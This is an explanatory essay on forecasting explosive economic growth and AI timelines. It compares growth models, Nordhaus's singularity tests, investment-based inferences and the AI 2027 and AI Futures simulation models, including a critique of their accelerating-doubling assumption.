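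With β = 1, doubling the machines doubles output directly. It also doubles the resources for research, which eventually makes technology about 25% better. Together, these effects raise output about 2.5-fold, so growth is hyperbolic with an exponent of 1.32. Any β above 0.68 raises the exponent above 1 and produces a pole.

The date of the pole is much less certain than its existence. If growth has reached 10% a year, the formula used earlier for population gives a pole 31 years away with β = 1 but 500 years away with β = 0.7.

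Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could exceed 30% a year without any technological progress, simply because the number of digital workers would rise so fast. This works if the cost of a digital worker is no more than

$150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

Each artificial worker would cost an estimated $15,000, based on the price of computing and a guess that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. The economy would then have to save and invest 20% of its output, which is a normal rate for a Western country. On Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ operations a second, each worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Cheaper hardware would reduce the share required. Returns to investment are constant in this model, so growth would be fast but steady, and output would not become infinite at a finite date.

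Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Davidson puts the probability of growth above 30% at more than 10% in his main conclusion and at about 30% in an appendix.

### Weak links

Other economists think a few tasks that are hard to automate could hold back growth even if AI takes over most of the others. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, observed that production needs many inputs, including land, energy, specialised workers, distribution and regulatory approval, and that the slowest to improve limits the whole process. Most of the price of electricity covers delivery, for example, so nearly free generation would have only a minor effect on the economy in the short run. He doubted that any single technology could set off very fast growth, but thought all new technologies together might do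 so in about a century and a half, or around 2150.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls such tasks weak links. Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will accelerate only when machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

Jones and Tonetti turn this into a formula. In their model, producing anything requires many tasks, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share s of the economy. Total output is then multiplied by

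[1 / (1 − s)]^(σ / (1 − σ))

| σ between tasks | Gain from infinitely productive software (s = 2%) | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive work (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 or more | Infinite | Infinite |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. At that value, machines that did a third of the economy's work with infinite productivity would give output a one-time increase of just under a fifth. Spread over ten years, that increase would add less than two percentage points a year to growth.

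#### How soon the weak links go

These calculations keep the set of tasks that machines can do fixed, but in reality the set keeps growing. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if it had stopped growing in 1950, US business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then. They therefore built a second model in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more ideas. They ran it with two sets of assumptions.

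In the slower case, machines' productivity at their tasks grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, the estimated gap in US business since 1950, and economic growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075. In the faster case, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, and the gap is 9.5 points. Economic growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. In the model, it becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

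That exception determines the long-run growth rate. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. In the slower case, the paths with and without permanent weak links are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from growth figures for most of this century which path the economy was on.

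There is also a middle case, in which machines take over almost everything but some task always remains for people. What happens then depends on a number, Φ, that measures how strongly ideas, machines and output reinforce one another. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth settles at

Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, which they set at 1% a year. With the slower set of assumptions Φ is 0.95, so growth eventually reaches 19% a year, although it takes far longer than a century to get there. If Φ were 0.90, the long-run rate would be 9%, and if it were 0.96, the rate would be 24%. No economist can measure Φ precisely enough to tell these apart.

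The inputs are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the tasks in each industry and judge how far each was automated in each decade, to estimate how quickly machines took over tasks in the past. They call this measurement "heroic". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the measured lead of machines over people in US business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

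### Where the two sides differ

The two sides disagree less than their elasticities suggest, because the elasticities measure different things. Davidson's is between capital and labour across the whole economy, and he argues that AI could push it above 1. Jones and Tonetti's σ is between tasks, and it stays at 0.3 even when their model has a pole. Within each task, a machine can replace a person completely. As machines become able to do more tasks, capital can replace labour more easily in the economy overall, and once they can do every task, no human bottleneck remains. Both sides therefore expect explosive growth if AI automates everything, but they disagree about how soon that will happen, if it ever does.

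Jones and Tonetti think people will still be doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Davidson accepts that people may always want a human carer, but he thinks businesses might reorganise their work to avoid the remaining human tasks. He puts the chance that a bottleneck prevents 30% growth at less than half.

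More recent work has not settled the matter. Jones and Tonetti list 2025 papers by Epoch AI and by Davidson and three co-authors among those that find explosive growth possible. They also list one by B. Jones, which suggests that bottlenecks could limit growth even if AI automates research. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also traces most of the disagreement to weak links. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine, and so forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The post quotes 13% growth by 2040 for Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but their March 2026 draft gives just under 10%. They warn that their numbers are preliminary.

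Erdil and Besiroglu complain that many who expect bottlenecks never calculate how much growth the bottlenecks would still allow. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at everything except tasks that now make up 5% of the economy, and people must always do those tasks. With σ = 0.3, the formula for weak links implies that output rises 3.6-fold and then stops accelerating. If the change takes 20 years, it adds about 7 percentage points to annual growth, well short of the 20% growth rate that Nordhaus uses to define a singularity. If it takes five years, it adds about 29 points, so growth passes 20% for a while and then falls back to the pace at which people improve at the remaining tasks.

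## Reading a date off the measured high-tech share

If a singularity requires information technology to take over most of the economy, signs of it should appear in official statistics beforehand. In a 2015 paper, Nordhaus worked out what his growth model predicts for figures that the US government already publishes and checked which predictions were coming true. He then extended the trends that fit the model to estimate when they would reach the level at which the model's growth passes 20% a year.

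### Seven signs

The first sign in the table concerns what consumers buy, and the other six concern how firms produce.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | US data | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods that are quickly getting cheaper | Shifts in spending slowed consumption growth by up to 0.1 points a year | No |
| Productivity growth rises | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014 and drifted down slightly | No |
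| Capital's share of income rises | Up by about 0.2 points a year since 1990 and 0.5 since 2000 | Yes |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | They fell by 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% a year from 2000 to 2012 | No |
| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly than output | No |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Yes |
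| Wages grow faster | Growth fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% after 2000 | No |

The five failures overlap as evidence. Wages tend to follow productivity, for example, so the two usually slow together. In a 2017 revision, Nordhaus also dropped consumer spending as a possible route to a singularity, because it cannot raise growth above that of the fastest-growing sector.

Kurzweil's complaint that GDP leaves out most of the value of digital products would apply to these tests too. Nordhaus considered this objection in 2015 and argued that consumers' purchases of information technology are only about 2.5% of GDP, so underestimating productivity growth in these products by 10 points a year would understate growth in the whole economy by just 0.025 points. But 2.5% of 10 points is 0.25 points, ten times his figure and about a fifth of average productivity growth. He also estimated the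 value of free time on the Internet at $135 billion a year, although the inputs he lists multiply to about $400 billion. These corrections weaken his case that productivity has not sped up at all, but they are far too small to hide growth heading for 20%. They hardly affect the two signs that are present, since both compare sums of money and do not depend on estimates of quality.

### From 40% to 80%

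In Nordhaus's simulation, growth crosses 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. In the US data, capital's share had risen by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. He projected that it would reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years depending on which years of data go into the regression. He does not state the starting share, but the date implies one of about 40%:

(80 − 40) / 0.47 = 85 years

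His summary table gives the same result as 100 years, give or take 20, which would be about 2115.

The regressions he published allow much larger changes than 20 years. The table starts every row from 40% in 2015.

| Data used | Points a year | Wait | Threshold date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy since 2000 | 0.47 | 85 years | 2100 |
| Businesses outside farming, since 2000 | 0.42 | 95 years | 2110 |
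| Businesses outside farming, since 1990 | 0.21 | 190 years | 2205 |
| Whole economy since 1990 | 0.19 | 211 years | 2226 |
| Whole economy since 1948 | 0.03 | 1,333 years | 3348 |
| Businesses outside farming, since 1948 | −0.04 | None | Never |

The date of 2100 therefore rests on about 13 years of unusually fast change, extrapolated for another 85. Nordhaus did not know why capital's share had risen. He noted that some analysts attributed much of the increase to housing or measurement errors, so he regarded his estimates as an upper bound. If the true trend is slower, the date would fall after 2100.

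The model's 80% level refers only to information capital, and Nordhaus counts all other capital with labour. The measured 40% also includes income from assets such as office blocks, pipelines and rented houses. Information equipment and intellectual property made up about a tenth of the US capital stock in 2012. If they earned a tenth of capital's income, the share to compare with 80% would be about 4%, or a little more because computers wear out quickly and their cost must be recovered sooner.

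The share also rises faster in the simulation than the straight line implies. With the elasticity of 1.25 that Nordhaus assumed, moving the share from 40% to 80% requires quality-adjusted capital per worker to grow almost 8,000-fold. If quality improves by 10% a year and the stock grows by 5% to 15% a year, that takes 36 to 60 years. An economy that takes 85 years is not following the model, so there is no particular reason to expect 20% growth when its capital share reaches 80%.

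Nordhaus gave dates only for the signs that were present. The absent signs have no date on current trends, because a quantity moving away from its threshold never reaches it. His date of 2100 is therefore best read as conditional on a singularity appearing in capital's share.

#### The 2021 version and a reply

Nordhaus published the paper in a journal in 2021 and still concluded that the singularity was not near. *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the updated results. Capital's share was growing by about half a percentage point a year and would take roughly a century to approach 100%. Information capital would need more than a century to dominate the capital stock. At half a point a year, a share that starts at 40% reaches 80% after 80 years, so the date is again about 2100.

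Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the tests provide two basic pieces of evidence against an early singularity. The first is that productivity growth, which is supposed to accelerate in a singularity, is not accelerating. The second is that trends in capital and information technology fit a singularity only on a timescale of a century or more. Judging from economic history alone, he would probably put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, but he kept a meaningful probability on a much earlier one. He added that even a singularity a hundred years away would be one of the most important facts about the future.

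Another participant thought the tests implied a chance of less than 10% by 2100. Nordhaus gives no probability, so the two readings can't be checked against his view. The gap between them shows that readers can infer little about the odds of the event from a threshold date.

Christiano did not think Nordhaus's method was more trustworthy than Roodman's fit to the long history of world output, which has a median explosion date of 2047, because Nordhaus uses a short run of data and makes stronger assumptions about how technology works. But he also thought Roodman's date was too early, because periods of slow growth tend to be followed by more slow growth, which Roodman's model ignores. He guessed that allowing for this would make the predicted date at least 20 to 40 years later. Adding that to 2047 gives 2067 to 2087, not far from Nordhaus's 2100.

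### What counts as high tech

The other sign that held in 2015 was information capital's growing share of all capital. Nordhaus extrapolated this share at its 1960–2012 growth rate and found that it would not reach 80% within a century. He did not give a year. The dates below come from his data and depend on what counts as information capital and which years are used to calculate the growth rate.

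| Information capital | 1960 | 1990 | 2012 | 80% at the growth rate since 1960 | 80% at the growth rate since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% | – | 2116 |
| Information processing equipment | 1.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 2234 | Never |
| Intellectual property, including software | 2.8% | 4.6% | 6.4% | 2171 | 2180 |
| Equipment and intellectual property | 4.6% | 9.1% | 10.1% | 2149 | 2449 |

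The share of computers and related equipment fell after 1990 even though they improved enormously, an instance of Baumol's effect. The share of software rose over the same period. A forecaster would conclude from the hardware share that the singularity was receding, but from the software share that it would arrive in the early twenty-second century.

The dates also depend on how the share is extrapolated. All of them assume that it grows by the same percentage every year, which cannot go on for long once it passes 80%. For equipment and intellectual property together, this assumption gives a wait of 137 years from 2012. The wait would be about 660 years if the share rose by the same number of percentage points each year, and about 220 years if the ratio of information capital to all other capital grew at a constant rate, as the formula for spending shares implies.

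Other definitions of the high-tech share give different starting levels. Computers made up about 2% of US consumer spending in 2000. Nordhaus also added up eleven information technology sectors, from semiconductors to telecommunications, and found that Americans bought $1,217 billion of their output in 2002, equal to about 11% of GDP. Businesses bought 77% of it. Some of those purchases went into making other products, and GDP does not count such purchases separately, so 11% overstates the sectors' contribution to the economy.

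More recent figures measure spending on AI. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) added up investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total was 1.2% of US GDP in 2025, and they forecast 2.4% for 2026. It covers the companies' spending worldwide, not just in the US, and includes some warehouses and offices.

The next table shows how far the starting share alone can move a date. It takes five starting shares and, as in the earlier two-sector example, assumes that the ratio of each share to the rest grows by 2.5% a year.

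| Definition | Share | Years to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment by five firms, 2025 | 1.2% | 176 |
| Computers in consumer spending, 2000 | 2.0% | 156 |
| AI investment by five firms, 2026 forecast | 2.4% | 148 |
| Information capital in the capital stock, 2012 | 10.1% | 87 |
| Sales of eleven information technology sectors, 2002 | 11% | 84 |

Between 2025 and 2026 the AI investment share is growing far faster than 2.5% a year. If its ratio to the rest of GDP kept doubling every year, five companies would be investing half of US GDP by 2031, nearly three times what all American businesses and households now invest in buildings, equipment and intellectual property. A year or two of very fast growth in a small share is therefore a poor guide to when that share will dominate, though it may still reflect what the companies expect.

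### Working back from investment

Wachter and Wachter use the companies' spending to estimate how much more productive AI has become. They reason that firms would not spend so much unless they expected it to pay, and they infer how large an improvement would justify an investment of that size.

They assume that the $155 billion the five firms invested in 2022 only replaced equipment that had worn out or become obsolete. At a depreciation rate of 25% a year, the firms must have owned 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion of AI capital. In the model, if AI becomes x times as productive, the firms want x times as much capital.

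From 2024 to 2027 the firms are expected to invest $2,452 billion. In the simplest version of the model, this money has to replace a quarter of the old stock, expand the stock x-fold in the first year, and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the three years after that:

2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (x − 1) + 3 × 0.25x]

The solution is x = 2.69. The investment would lose money if AI productivity had risen less than about 2.7-fold.

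Nearly half of the $2,452 billion is the estimate for 2027, for which none of the five companies has published a forecast. If they invested no more in 2027 than in 2026, x would be 2.4. Data centre buildings last much longer than chips, and with an average depreciation rate of 15% the same calculation gives 2.2. For individual firms, the implied jump ranges from 2.0 at Amazon to 6.1 at Oracle.

The calculation measures what managers believe, and Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers can be wrong. Telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than their customers needed. Firms may also overbuild because each hopes to win a race that will have only one or two winners. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* points out that the productivity jump would be an overestimate in either case. Cautious managers could make it an underestimate.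 Wachter and Wachter concede that the jump appears in investment data but not yet in productivity data, so it does not contradict Nordhaus's test of productivity growth.

#### Three scenarios for 2030

The jump alone has a modest effect, because the AI sector started at only about 3% of output. Most of the growth in the model comes from further jumps of the same size. Wachter and Wachter assume independent 50% chances of a further jump in 2029 and in 2030.

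| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI share of output | Output added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8.0% | 5.4% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.0% | 19.7% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 38.7% | 58.2% |

The paper's introduction gives the added output in the singularity scenario as about 40%, but the abstract and the detailed results both give 58%. The higher figure is consistent with the model, because a sector that starts at 3.1% of output and grows almost twentyfold adds a little under 60% to the total.

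This "singularity" is milder than the one Nordhaus had in mind. An extra 58% over seven years is about 7% a year, on top of ordinary growth of around 2.5%. Growth might reach 20% for one year around 2030, when the second jump arrives, but would then fall back.

After 2030, the model has a 4% chance of another jump each year, which Wachter and Wachter derive from stock prices. They reason that investors who accept a dividend yield of about 1% must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. A 2.7-fold jump adds 170%, so a 4% annual chance of one gives expected growth of about 7%. Expected growth in the model therefore settles at about 7% a year even when AI makes up nearly the whole economy. In the singularity scenario, the expected AI share in 2050 is 57%, with an 80% forecast interval from 39% to 82%.

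The probabilities of the three scenarios come from an assumed 50% chance of a jump in a given year, not from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a jump will occur. Changing that number would leave the shares in the table the same but change the probability of each.

| Yearly chance of a further jump | Moderate | Transformative | Singularity | Average AI share |
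|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 21% |
| 25% | 56% | 38% | 6% | 14% |
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 10% |

The length of the window is a further assumption. It limits the number of jumps, which sets the upper end of the 8% to 39% range across scenarios. With a third year and a 50% chance of a jump in it, one path in eight would have three further jumps, and on that path AI would make up about 63% of output. Windfall Trust advises readers to treat the two higher scenarios as tails and plan around the moderate one. That is sensible for anyone who doubts the 50% assumption, but in the model those two scenarios have a combined probability of 75%.

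### The Stanford tracker

Nordhaus hoped that others would keep repeating his tests. In June 2026 a research group at Stanford University launched a monthly dashboard that does so, first as the Takeoff Tracker and later as the Transformation Tracker. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), the update of 1 July rates twelve indicators for the United States:

| Rating | Indicators |
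|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software relative to research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, of total productivity and of output per hour; energy consumption; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |
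| Contradictory evidence | None |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. At the June launch, all twelve of its ratings were neutral, including the one for real interest rates.

The lab rates each indicator by comparing it with a simulated history in which nothing unusual happens:

1. It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimates how long deviations from the trend tend to last.
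2. It simulates the years after 2019 many times, on the assumption that the trend stopped in 2010 and the indicator has fluctuated around its 2010 level since then.
3. It takes the average of the latest year of real data and finds where it falls among the simulations.

A value at or above the 95th percentile is strong evidence, and one from the 80th up to the 95th is mild evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile is contradictory.

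If nothing had changed since 2010, each indicator would still have a 5% chance of a strong rating and a 15% chance of a mild one by luck. Twelve indicators would then average 0.6 strong, 1.8 mild and 2.4 contradictory ratings. The actual count of two strong, four mild and no contradictory ratings looks like more than luck, but the indicators overlap too much to calculate an exact probability.

The second step strongly affects these results. Because the simulations hold the trend flat after 2010, an indicator that keeps rising at its old pace will eventually earn a strong rating. The lab chose this deliberately because it regards a trend's persistence as evidence. But it describes both of its strong indicators, which are closely related to the two signs Nordhaus found in 2015, as continuing upward trends that began long before the current AI boom. To learn whether AI has changed anything,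 a forecaster would have to apply a stricter test and compare each indicator with its old trend extended to the present.

The lab left out one of Nordhaus's signs, the ratio of capital to output, because it is unclear which way the ratio should move. Firms might accumulate computers before automation raises output by much, which would push the ratio up. But once machines can run production without people, each unit of capital should produce more and more, and the ratio should fall. Nordhaus counted its slow fall as evidence against a singularity. If the lab is right, that test was not valid and his score was two signs out of six.

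### Whether the shares move in time

Nordhaus expected enough warning signs before a singularity for people to prepare. His model would provide them, because the economy's ability to replace labour with capital never changes and capital's share of income takes decades to rise. But if machines suddenly became able to replace workers, capital's share up to that point would reflect the old technology, and extending its trend would not help predict the date of the change. Income statistics would show the singularity only once income that used to go to workers was already going to capital.

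Wachter and Wachter's scenarios show how badly an extrapolation could fail. In their model, AI's share of output rises from about 3% to about 8% in the five years to the end of 2027, or one point a year. Extending that line gives 39% in 2058. The singularity and moderate scenarios have identical data up to 2027, but the share reaches 39% in the early 2030s in the singularity scenario and stays near 8% in the moderate one.

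The Stanford Digital Economy Lab accepts that its dashboard is not an early-warning system. It chose direct measures of economic impact over more speculative leading indicators, reasoning that a transformation should eventually show up in those measures. The main exception is the real interest rate, which can rise in advance. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest.

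Economists disagree about how strong that signal would be. In Wachter and Wachter's model, with typical risk aversion, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point even when AI makes up the whole economy, because people also save more against uncertainty. Windfall Trust contrasts this with a 2026 paper by Chow and colleagues, who find a large effect on interest rates. A forecaster who follows Chow and colleagues would take today's mildly elevated rates as a sign that investors do not expect explosive growth soon. In Wachter and Wachter's model, rates would look much the same whether or not a singularity was coming.

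Investment also rises before income does, since firms have to build data centres before they can earn anything from them. The doubling of AI investment from 1.2% to 2.4% of GDP is therefore more useful as a warning than capital's share of income, but less reliable, because a bubble would produce the same increase.

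## Simulating a model to get a distribution of dates

An extrapolation gives one date at a time, so a forecaster who is unsure of several inputs has to change them one by one and repeat the calculation. Monte Carlo forecasting varies them all together:

1. Write a model that turns a set of inputs into a date.
2. Give each uncertain input a probability distribution instead of a single value.
3. Draw a random value for every input and calculate the date.
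4. Do this thousands of times and put the dates in order.

When the dates from 10,000 runs are sorted from earliest to latest, the 1,000th is the 10th percentile, the 5,000th is the median and the 9,000th is the 90th percentile. Runs in which the event never happens go at the end of the list.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supplies inputs for a small example. It forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland thought this would take a time horizon of 10 working years at 80% success, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. In March 2025 the best model managed 15 minutes. The paper puts the horizon's doubling time at 4.5 months, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 9. If the doubling time stays constant, the middle values give 16.3 doublings and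 a wait of 73 months, until spring 2031. Drawing the required horizon and the doubling time at random gives a median in early 2031 and an 80% forecast interval from late 2027 to 2037.

With ten thousand runs, that median has a random error of about two weeks. A million runs would cut the error to a day or two, but the interval would still be about ten years wide, because its width comes from uncertainty about the inputs.

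### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Cotra estimated when developers would be able to afford the computation needed to train transformative AI. The amount needed was unknown, so she based several estimates, called anchors, on biology. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds, about 30 years, performs 10²⁴ operations in total. The nervous systems of all the animals that lived over the course of evolution performed about 10⁴¹. Her other anchors mostly fall between these two. They start from the size of the brain or the genome and estimate how much training a neural network of comparable size would need. Cotra put a probability distribution around each anchor, gave each distribution a weight, and added them together.

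She then projected how much computation developers could buy. Spending would double every two years until it reached about 1% of the largest economy's output, and computation per dollar would double about every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that developers can afford the required computation by then.

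Together, these trends close a tenfold gap in about two and a half years. At that rate, closing the gap of 17 factors of ten between a childhood and all of evolution takes more than 40 years, and longer once spending reaches its limit. This is a large part of why Cotra's forecast had a median of about 2050 but reached 80% probability only around 2100.

In 2022 she moved her median earlier, to about 2040, partly because she had decided that AI able to automate AI research would be enough. This part of the shift came from a change in her requirements, not from a new measurement of the trends.

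### Davidson's compute-centred model

In 2023 Davidson published a model whose trends, unlike Cotra's, depend on what AI can already do. At each step, the computation and software available determine what share of tasks AI can perform. AI then works alongside people on better chips and better software, the economy grows, and companies spend more on AI. The results become the starting point for the next step.

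Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ operations, and training AI able to do 20% of those tasks would take 10,000 times fewer. At the pace in Cotra's model, crossing that gap takes about ten years. With the feedback and faster growth in spending, Davidson's median was about three years. He gave a 25% chance that it would take less than a year and a 20% chance that it would take more than ten.

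This interval describes how long the transition lasts. The date the transition starts still depends mainly on the training requirement, which is as uncertain as it was for Cotra.

### The AI 2027 model

Lifland and Jurkovic wrote their forecast to support *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025 by AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI becomes superintelligent within about a year of the first superhuman coder. Their simulation estimates only when that coder arrives, which would mark the start of a possible feedback loop rather than 20% economic growth.

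The first of their two methods extends METR's time horizons, as in the small example, but with more inputs:

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Present horizon at 80% success | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Required horizon (80% range) | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that doubling times stay constant, shrink or lengthen | 45%, 45%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% |
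| Time to make the coder fast and cheap | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Companies' lead over their public models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |

Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before if doubling times are shrinking, or 10% more if they are lengthening. In the simulation, all AI progress also speeds up as AI begins to help with research.

The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR has used to compare people and AI systems. The forecaster estimates when AI will match the best humans on these tasks, then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between the benchmark and real work, such as the need to handle large codebases and to work without ready-made tests. Lifland's medians for the gaps add up to 42.5 months at the 2024 rate of progress.

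The median of the simulated total is higher than the sum of the medians, because the distributions have long upper tails. For instance, Lifland's median for making the coder fast and cheap is 6.9 months in this method, with a range from 1 to 48, but a lognormal distribution with that range has an average of about 22 months. Lifland and Jurkovic also assume the gaps tend to be large or small together, which makes both very early and very late dates more likely than independent draws would.

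FutureSearch, a forecasting company, applied the second method with its own inputs. The table gives the medians and 80% forecast intervals from April 2025.

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| Benchmark and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| After adjusting for other factors | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

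Lifland's median of 2027 from the first method is about four years earlier than the small example gives, although the main inputs are the same. The difference comes mostly from the shrinking doubling times and AI's help with research.

#### A pole that does not depend on the data

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym published a long critique of the model and its code. His main target was the shrinking doubling times. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, n doublings take

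4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

As n grows, this approaches 45 months and never exceeds it. The curve therefore has a pole around the end of 2028, and its date depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%, not on the present or required horizon.

| Present and required horizon | Doublings | Wait at a constant pace | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes, 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
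| 15 minutes, 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 minutes, 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |
| 15 nanoseconds, 10 years | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

In the last row, AI starts 60 billion times less capable on this measure but reaches the required level only eight months later. The shape of the curve also explains why Lifland and Jurkovic got the same median year even though their estimates of the required horizon differed by a factor of 80.

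The original model treated both the 10% and the present horizon as certain, although METR's estimate of the horizon has a wide margin of error. The runs labelled "exponential" grew faster than any exponential once the simulation added AI's help with research. The physicist ran that part of the model backwards and found that it implied a much larger speed-up since 2022 than the 3–30% Jurkovic himself estimated.

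Another complaint was that the simulation did not use the write-up's logistic curve for RE-Bench. That curve, fitted to past scores, predicts that AI will match the best humans during 2026. The simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen, and Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

The physicist then showed how little METR's 11 data points could settle. He fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable constants, and both matched closely. One became infinite by 2030, while the other was still at a few months. He also drew six possible futures, endorsing none of them, and noted when each would reach the two required horizons:

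| Assumption about time horizons | Jurkovic's requirement | Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| Shrinking doubling times and AI's help with research, with Jurkovic's middle values | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The pace of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually, without a pole | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| The average pace since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
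| Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

#### The reply

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid the physicist a $500 bounty for the mistakes he found. They agreed that a graph they had used to publicise the forecast did not represent the model's typical output, and they withdrew one of their arguments for accelerating growth. But they still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility.

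The forecasters defended the accelerating curve by arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, because it requires few new skills. They conceded that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. They said that if growth did not accelerate by itself, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be significantly lower but still above 10%.

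The deeper disagreement was about how much support a model needs before anyone acts on it. The physicist wants strong support from data or theory. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that a forecast should include every important factor, even unmeasured ones, and that theirs was the least bad model available. They first said the criticisms would not move their overall median much, but Lifland later edited this to say that the resulting changes might move it significantly.

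By then Lifland had already revised the model, replacing the fixed 10% with a distribution and letting the acceleration begin later in some runs. The median from the time-horizon method moved from 2027 to 2029, and the upper end of its interval rose from 2039 to 2052. The second method's median moved from 2028 to 2030. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

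The physicist is right that the data could not justify this curve over the alternatives. The early dates are therefore poorly supported, but they could still be right, and a constant doubling time is also an assumption. The model's 45% chance of accelerating growth is a judgment about the difficulty of long tasks.

### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project replaced both methods at the end of 2025. In *AI Futures Model*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumes AI helps less before then.

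Its central quantity is effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with the efficiency of the software. The forecaster chooses the time horizon that an automated coder would need, and the model works out how much effective compute that takes. Software efficiency S improves at the speed

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

where β measures how much harder further improvements become as software gets better. Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. AI raises both, and so speeds up the growth of S.

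The model's output still depends heavily on whether later doublings of the time horizon are easier than earlier ones. When one reader set the input so that all doublings were equally hard, the model's date for the automated coder was 2042.

#### What moved the medians in April 2026

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought both main forecasts forward by more than a year. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update lists several causes:

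- They switched to METR's new task suite.
- They added results for new models, including Claude Opus 4.6.
- They shortened their estimates of the present doubling time, which had been 5.5 months, to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
- Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one.

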